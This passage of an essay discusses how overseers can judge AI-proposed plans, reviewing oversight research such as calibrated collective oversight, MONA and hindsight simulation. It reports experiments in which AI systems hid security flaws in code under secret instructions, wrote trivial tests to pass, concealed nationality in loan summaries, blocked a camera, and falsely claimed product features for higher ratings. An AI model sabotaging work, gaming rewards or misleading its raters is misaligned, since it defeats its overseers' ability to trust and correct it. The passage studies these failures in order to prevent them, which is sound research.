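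Gandhi wrote that the decision might be "politically unsound and unwise" but was religiously sound, so he wasn't defending it mainly by its expected results. He saw nonviolence as a limit on the movement that no benefit could outweigh. Nehru and most of the Congress had accepted nonviolence as a method and expected to judge it by results. A stop rule can't work well when the people running a campaign disagree about whether the rule protects a principle or improves the campaign's chances of success.

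The stop hurt the movement. People had already spent months in jail, and the government used the lull to arrest Gandhi on 10 March, after which a judge sentenced him to six years. Nobody can say whether continuing would have been worse, since the tax strike never took place. Nehru's later view is probably the best guide, because he had been angry about the decision and had no wish to make it look good. Even so, a local suspension in the disorderly districts, with a review date, would have been worth considering before a national one with no end date.

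The movement had also lacked a rule for stopping while it had the advantage. In December 1921, shortly before the Prince of Wales was due to visit Calcutta, Reading had offered to free many prisoners and hold a conference on India's constitution if the Congress called off civil disobedience. Das wanted to accept, arguing that the Congress could resume the fight if the conference failed. Gandhi insisted on the release of several other prisoners and a date for the conference, and by the time he gave way, the offer was no longer available. Das thought they had lost the chance of a lifetime, but Nehru doubted that much would have come of it. If the leaders had agreed beforehand on the minimum they would accept, they could at least have answered in time.

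In 1930, before the Salt March, Gandhi changed his rule. D. G. Tendulkar's biography *Mahatma* quotes him saying that if violence broke out, he would not retrace his steps as he had at Bardoli. Once civil disobedience had begun, it "must not be stopped" while a single resister was free or alive. This meant the government could no longer end the campaign by provoking a riot, but it also removed a safeguard. Gandhi partly made up for that by planning to start with only members of his ashram, or religious community, and others who had accepted its discipline, and to let everyone else join later. The campaign continued despite that year's riots.

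An overseer could borrow from both versions. The signs for stopping should be things the plan's own side controls, such as how many volunteers have finished their training. Each sign needs a level, a date and a named person who checks it. The overseer should specify in the rule whether crossing the level stops the whole plan or only part of it, and what would allow a restart.

### A bar that moves by itself

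Someone who oversees an AI that makes hundreds of small decisions can't set the bar by hand each time. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts it automatically, which they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. The AI suggests several actions and gives each a score $U$ for how useful it looks. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, who may be weaker AI models, also score every action. If overseer $i$ gives action $a$ the score $s_i(a)$ and the default $a_0$ the score $s_i(a_0)$, the penalty for the action is

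$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |s_i(a) - s_i(a_0)|.$$

For example, suppose three overseers rate the default 2, 2 and 3 for riskiness and a bold action 5, 4 and 3. The bold action's penalty, $\Delta$, is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. The system picks the action with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ is the current level of caution. If the bold action looks one point more useful than the default, the system chooses it only while $\lambda$ is below 0.2.

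The penalty counts differences in either direction, so an overseer who thinks the bold action is much *safer* than the default adds as much to the penalty as one who thinks it is much riskier. This is a reasonable guard against unexpected side effects, but it works against any unusual plan, including an unusually good one.

After each decision, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

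$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\text{loss}_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and slightly less cautious after a harmless one.

Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ decisions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

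where $\lambda_0$ is the starting level of caution and $\bar\lambda$ is a level at which the system always picks the default. The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero. It doesn't assume that future cases will resemble past ones, so the limit holds even if an opponent chooses them.

The limit can take a long time to become useful. With a 5 percent target, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\bar\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it allows an average loss of 16 percent over the first 100 decisions and about 6 percent over the first 1,000. It is therefore more useful for a coding assistant, which might make 1,000 decisions in a day, than for a government, which won't choose that many national strategies in a century.

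The experiments suit the method better. In one, a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the fixes, each seeing only the proposed change and four random files.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes chosen with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
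|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to most of its targets, which is impressive given how poorly informed the reviewers were. In a variant where the share of sabotaged fixes jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through, it stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while a voting rule that also adjusted itself overshot badly. But caution meant solving fewer problems. With a 5 percent target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the default, compared with 17 points more without oversight (though some of those solutions contained the hidden flaw).

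The second experiment used text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15 percent lowered the measured violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no clear loss of reward. With a target of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent, but the average reward fell from 54 to 39.5.

Overman and Bayati don't test plans whose losses come before their benefits, so we can only infer from the update rule how the method would treat them. Suppose a plan has a loss in each of its first three steps and a large benefit in the fourth, and the system counts each loss as 1. Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and let $\lambda$ start at 0. Continuing looks one point more useful than stopping and has a penalty of 1, so the system continues while $\lambda$ is below 1.

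| Step | Caution before the step | Decision | Loss | Caution after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Continue | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | Continue | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | Continue | 1 | 1.35 |

At the fourth step, caution is above 1, so the system abandons the plan after taking every loss and just before the benefit. Each quiet round then lowers caution by only 0.05, so the system chooses the default eight times before it will try a similar plan. The benefit would have lowered caution no more than a quiet round does, because the smallest possible loss is zero.

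People can behave the same way without a formula. A board that becomes more cautious after every bad quarter will tend to cancel a plan with early costs near the point where those costs are highest and the benefits are closest.

Changing the definition of a loss could help. Overman and Bayati did something similar in the text adventures, where they counted only violations beyond those in the least harmful available action. For an early-cost plan, the system could count only costs beyond the written forecast. If a company expects to lose 30 percent of its revenue in the first quarter and loses 28, the system records no loss. If the company loses 45 percent, the system records a loss and caution rises. In the three-step example, costs that matched the forecast would leave caution at zero (if the system doesn't let it go negative), and the plan would reach its fourth step.

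An adviser could avoid this by forecasting early costs so high that nothing would count as a surprise. The approval rule discourages that, because a higher forecast also raises $C$. In the earlier example with a 51 percent chance of success, raising the forecast early cost from 30 to 38 points would make the plan's value negative, and the overseer would veto it.

The overseer could instead wait and score the whole plan when its results are known. Overman and Bayati extend their guarantee to losses that appear late, but the delay loosens the limit. If an organisation makes 40 decisions a year and each takes three years to judge, the limit after ten years is 30 percentage points looser than with immediate results.

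Changing the loss on approved plans cannot solve the problem of false vetoes. The method assumes that the default is harmless, so it records zero loss whenever the system chooses the default, even if the rejected plan would have been far better. Correcting this would require estimating the loss from each veto and counting it too, which would break the assumption behind the guarantee. The method also controls an average, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. An overseer who used it for routine decisions would still need to judge by hand any plan with a serious chance of irreversible loss.

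## What approvals and vetoes teach the AI in training

A veto stops one plan. If developers also train the AI on the overseer's verdicts, the veto makes the AI less likely to propose similar plans in future. Training therefore changes which options the AI suggests, whereas Calibrated Collective Oversight only chose among options that an AI had already suggested.

The AI can end up much more cautious than the overseer. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries out answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. Developers usually also penalise the AI for drifting from its original behaviour. If that penalty has weight $\beta$, and two answers earn average scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, ideal training multiplies the odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by

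$$e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}.$$

Suppose an AI adviser proposes an early-cost plan half the time and a safer plan the other half. The overseer approves 20 percent of the early-cost plans and 80 percent of the safer ones, and each approval scores 1. Training with $\beta = 0.2$ lowers the odds of an early-cost proposal from 1:1 to about 1:20. The overseer would still approve one in five early-cost plans but now rarely sees one, and may conclude that the AI shares their doubts.

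### Why rating single answers favours quick rewards

The simplest way to score advice is to ask people how much they like it when they read it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers rely too heavily on such ratings, which favour what pleases people now over what helps them later. Its main concern is plans with early benefits and late drawbacks. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive when they used AI but gradually lost expertise. Ratings that miss late drawbacks will also miss late benefits, so they will probably penalise plans whose drawbacks come first.

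The paper argues from a review of research and doesn't test a better training method. It also explains that training for a longer view is hard because long-run effects are slow to measure and people's lives change for many reasons besides the AI they use. Recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back, but people also return to things that harm them.

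Denton and colleagues also raise the problem of paternalism. If an AI adviser is trained on what its developer thinks a union's members will be glad of in five years, it could push them into a strike they want to avoid. The members should decide how much to give up now for a later benefit.

### Approval training

Developers can instead ask the overseer to forecast how useful each step will be. Farquhar and colleagues do this in Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the AI to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

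$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected total of all later rewards up to the final step $T$, with more distant rewards discounted more heavily by $\gamma$. The AI can therefore learn to take an action because it leads to high reward many steps later, even if no one understands why it works.

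MONA trains the AI to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The training is short-sighted, or myopic, because later scores never count towards earlier actions. But the AI can still learn long-term plans if the overseer sees their value.

Suppose the company that might withdraw its best-selling product before the replacement is ready faces the same stakes as the campaign in the veto calculation. It would lose 30 points at the start and, if the withdrawal works, make a gain after three years that is worth 72.9 points today. Ordinary reinforcement learning would count the loss and whatever gain later arrived, while MONA would use the overseer's forecast in place of the later gain. If the overseer gives the plan a 60 percent chance of working, the forecast is worth 43.7 points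 and the total is about +14, so training with MONA encourages the plan.

### What MONA prevented in three tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as changing how people will measure success and then exploiting the change.

| Test | Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
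|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven Development | Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Trivial tests, and bad code that passed them | Better code, as measured by separate tests |
| Loan Application | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hiding the nationality in the summary's tone | Deciding about as well as possible without the nationality |
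| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

In the first two tests, a language model received the same scores for each step under both methods, which differed only in whether a later score could reinforce an earlier step. Under ordinary training, the programming model eventually wrote the same easy test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. An adviser that helps define a plan's success could similarly choose a target the company will hit anyway.

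In the artificial loan data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality, but under ordinary training the first model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for some nationalities. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid its use of nationality. So removing a penalty for bad reasoning doesn't guarantee that an AI will reason openly.

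In the camera test, which takes place on a small grid, the researchers varied the quality of the forecasts by starting with perfect ones and adding random errors. When the errors were large, an AI trained one step at a time often failed at the task. Counting results a few steps ahead in training restored good performance, and there was still a range in which the AI didn't hack, but the hacking returned when training counted results too far ahead.

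Random errors are less harmful than the mistakes an overseer is likely to make, because they sometimes favour a good plan and sometimes count against it. An overseer who dislikes visible losses will repeatedly underrate plans that begin with losses, and more training will teach the AI that dislike more thoroughly. Gandhi's colleagues would probably have given the salt plan a low score in January 1930, and MONA has no later step that would correct that score.

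### Why the forecast has to come before the result

If the overseer scores a step after seeing its result, the AI could earn approval by doing anything that makes the result look good, including things the overseer didn't notice.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the loan test. They had a separate, unchanging model make a loan decision from each summary, then scored the summary by how successful the decision was. Although training still optimized only one step ahead, the AI learned to slant its summaries so that the other model responded to the applicant's nationality without being told what it was.

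They rank ways of producing the approval score, starting with the safest:

1. The overseer forecasts how much the step would help if the overseer carried out the rest of the plan.
2. The overseer forecasts how much it would help if the AI carried on, without seeing what the AI does.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the plan in a simulator and scores the result.
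5. The AI finishes the plan in a simulator and the overseer scores the result.
6. The AI finishes the plan in the real world, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The MONA paper argues that the overseer should often be able to forecast what the AI will do next, because people can recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out. The AI can also explain a new idea before the overseer scores it. That would prevent some mistaken vetoes but give the AI a reason to oversell the idea. MONA removes the incentive to arrange a high score later, but it leaves the incentive to impress the overseer now. This gap is serious because AI can argue well for bad plans.

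### The price of MONA, and when to pay it

An AI trained with MONA should not learn harmful strategies that people can't follow, but it won't learn excellent ones they can't follow either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and think the tradeoff is probably worthwhile for AI that is far more capable than people. They say Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to get from MONA because the move's value surprised human experts.

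They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still notice and fix most reward hacking, and suggested better monitoring first. They saw MONA as most valuable where the measure of success is unreliable and people can't safely judge the AI's steps along the way. They also suggested it for special cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so a developer should check whether these conditions now apply rather than assume that MONA is still unnecessary. A political campaign that risks a massacre meets these conditions much more clearly than a pricing experiment does.

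The main practical question is whether the method works with an ordinary overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect forecasts in the camera test with forecasts from simple models trained on examples.

| Training method | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
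| MONA with the best learned forecasts | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety because the AI did neither thing about 88 percent of the time. As Heath notes, an AI that can barely move a box has little chance to block a camera. The runs with learned forecasts had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might produce a useful AI or bring back the hacking. For now, the result mainly shows that good approval scores are hard to build, even for a game on a four-by-four grid.

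Other researchers have stopped rewarding outcomes for a different reason. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) rewards only an AI agent's planning process, because the models that score final answers are open to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) argues the opposite for problems with checkable answers, where rewards for the final result are reliable and hard to game, while a learned model that scores each step can be biased. Both can be right, because nobody can check a five-year strategy the way a computer checks a sum.

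### Outcome training with simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to give raters hindsight without making anyone wait. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has four steps:

1. The AI advises a real or simulated user.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A second AI model, or the same one in another role, simulates what happens next.
4. A rater sees the simulated result and scores the advice.

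Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) is meant to stop an adviser from earning high ratings by raising false hopes. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. In RLHS, the prediction comes from a simulator that doesn't read the conversation, so misleading claims shouldn't raise the adviser's rating.

The researchers tested this with advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a user needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0 and an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid.

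When simulated users rated the advice immediately, the adviser learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one set of runs, its satisfaction ratings were close to the maximum, but the average score for what users actually got was −0.71. When users rated the advice after seeing simulated outcomes, that score was +0.18. It was still +0.12 with a much smaller simulator, so the simulator didn't have to be very accurate for this task.

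Liang and colleagues then tested the trained advisers on 200 people.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for what the person got | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two advisers about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that on-the-spot ratings reward short-term appeal, at least in shopping.

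It is weaker evidence about early-cost plans. None of these tasks asked people to accept a loss now for a larger gain years later, and a product either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Liang and colleagues say that longer, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulations. They also show how much a short preview could miss. If the rater sees outcomes up to step $N$, the unseen part can change the comparison between two advisers by as much as

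$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. With yearly steps and a 10 percent discount, a preview of only the first year leaves out up to 90 percent of the possible difference. A seven-year preview still leaves out up to 48 percent. A preview that shows the early costs and stops before the benefits would teach the AI to avoid every early-cost plan.

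### Outcome training with real events

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, use real outcomes to train a forecaster. The model reads news published before a cut-off date and gives the probability $p$ that some event will happen. A separate model checks later news, and the forecaster's reward is

$$y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This rule gives the best average reward to honest probabilities. If events of some kind happen 34 percent of the time, always forecasting 34 percent earns an average of −0.64, while always forecasting 90 percent earns −1.56.

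The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 5,120 questions. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, where lower is better. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not had this training scored 0.211. The average gap between the trained model's stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from about 22 to 10 percentage points.

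These are large gains, and better forecasts would help any overseer. But the training teaches a model to predict events, not to devise plans. The events were also outside the model's control and resolved within days or weeks, two advantages that most strategic plans lack.

### How outcomes can teach the wrong lesson

Slow results are the hardest problem to avoid. Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after the model's original training data ended, which was practical because the forecasts covered days or weeks. Testing three-year forecasts the same way would take about three years.

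Luck also matters more when outcomes are few. If an event with a 34 percent chance happens, the forecaster who said 90 percent gets a better reward than the one who said 34. Such luck mostly averages out over 5,120 questions, but not over an organisation's handful of strategies. To reliably distinguish a type of plan that works half the time from one that works 34 percent of the time, the organisation would need about 145 completed plans of each type. Until then, training could reinforce a reckless plan because it happened to work.

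Simulators are fast but can be wrong. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model that simulated buyers predicted their responses with 61.6 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was above 50 percent for about four in five buyers. That might be enough for early testing, but it is a poor basis for a costly strategy. A simulator's faults can also be hard to see. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) notes that a description of a user may look reasonable but omit information the simulator needs to reproduce that user's behaviour. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated users that gave the most accurate feedback were the least realistic in conversation. A developer who picks the most lifelike simulator may therefore get less accurate feedback for training.

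Finally, an AI can influence the result or how people measure it. A company might reward its adviser if a fifth of customers order the replacement by June. The adviser could then recommend discounts so deep that the company loses money on every order. RLHS keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input, so the AI can't use it to influence the simulator. That is easy when the only input needed is which television somebody bought. Simulating a strategy requires the plan itself, which the adviser wrote and could use to influence the simulator.

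Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for this reason. They accept that it may stop an AI from flattering its users, but they think it encourages multi-step hacks. They would rather use forecasts and deal with flattery in other ways. RLHS and MONA therefore have different weaknesses, and neither has been tested on a case where an honest adviser must recommend a painful plan.

### One early-cost proposal under each method

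Suppose the plan to withdraw the best-selling product really has a 60 percent chance of working, and that keeping the product is worth 0.

| How the developer scores the proposal | Score for withdrawing the product |
|---|---|
| On-the-spot rating by a manager | Probably below the score for keeping it |
| MONA, if the overseer forecasts a 60% chance | +14 |
| MONA, if the overseer forecasts a 30% chance | −8 |
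| RLHS, with an accurate three-year simulation | +43 in 60% of runs and −30 in the rest, for an average of +14 |
| RLHS, with an accurate one-year simulation | −30 |
| RLHS, with a three-year simulation that gives a 90% chance | +36 on average |

Rating advice on the spot can teach the AI to stop proposing the withdrawal or to play down the 30-point loss. MONA teaches it whatever the overseer believes about the plan, while RLHS teaches it whatever the simulator predicts, provided the simulation runs long enough.

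How raters give their verdicts also affects what the AI learns. Liang and colleagues' raters chose the better of two answers. If a rater sees only one simulated future for each plan, a plan with a 34 percent chance of success will lose about two thirds of its comparisons with a safe alternative. This could happen even if success were worth 200 points after three years, making the plan worth about +20 on average. Showing raters many simulated futures for each plan would help them judge long shots more fairly.

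### Which method makes which mistake

Approval training should produce more false vetoes, and outcome training more false approvals. Imagine that an AI could learn any of 100 early-cost plans:

- 30 are good, and the overseer can see why.
- 10 are good, but they baffle the overseer.
- 10 are bad, but they look sensible and score well on the chosen measure.
- 50 are bad and score badly.

With a careful overseer who spots the bad plans, approval training teaches the AI the 30 good plans that the overseer understands, but not the 10 that baffle the overseer. Outcome training with plenty of results teaches all 40 good plans, along with the 10 bad ones that exploit the measure. If each good plan gains 20 points, outcome training does better as long as each bad plan loses less than 20. But a single plan that loses 500 points would cancel the gains from 25 baffling good ones.

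This comparison overstates the benefit of outcome training if a cautious overseer still reviews every proposal. The overseer would probably veto the 10 baffling plans anyway, and might approve some of the bad ones because they look sensible. Outcome training therefore prevents false vetoes only if the overseer sometimes trusts the AI's record enough to approve a plan they don't understand.

Real outcomes can't correct the vetoes either, because vetoed plans are never carried out and their outcomes are never observed (the selective labels problem). RLHS has the advantage that its simulator can score vetoed plans, but nobody can check those scores against what would have happened.

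Better-informed overseers should narrow the gap. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal forecasts, MONA finds a policy that earns as much reward as any other. They also prove that if the forecasts correctly predict how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained AI does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect training and a reward that measures the right thing. Even so, they show that an AI trained on approval can do better than copying its overseer, by choosing the best next step each time.

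But making the overseer's forecasts more accurate can also bring back false approvals. In the loan test, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. An overseer who trusted the market would then unknowingly reward the hack. Asking a strong forecaster about particular facts, such as how many customers would wait six months for the replacement, would be safer than asking whether the plan will score well. The overseer would still have to judge whether those facts make the plan good.

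Practising on historical cases, whose outcomes the AI in training did not influence, could also help overseers. If the overseer learns to recognise four of the 10 baffling plans but also starts approving two of the bad ones, the four plans add 80 points, so the change is worthwhile only if each bad plan loses less than 40 points.
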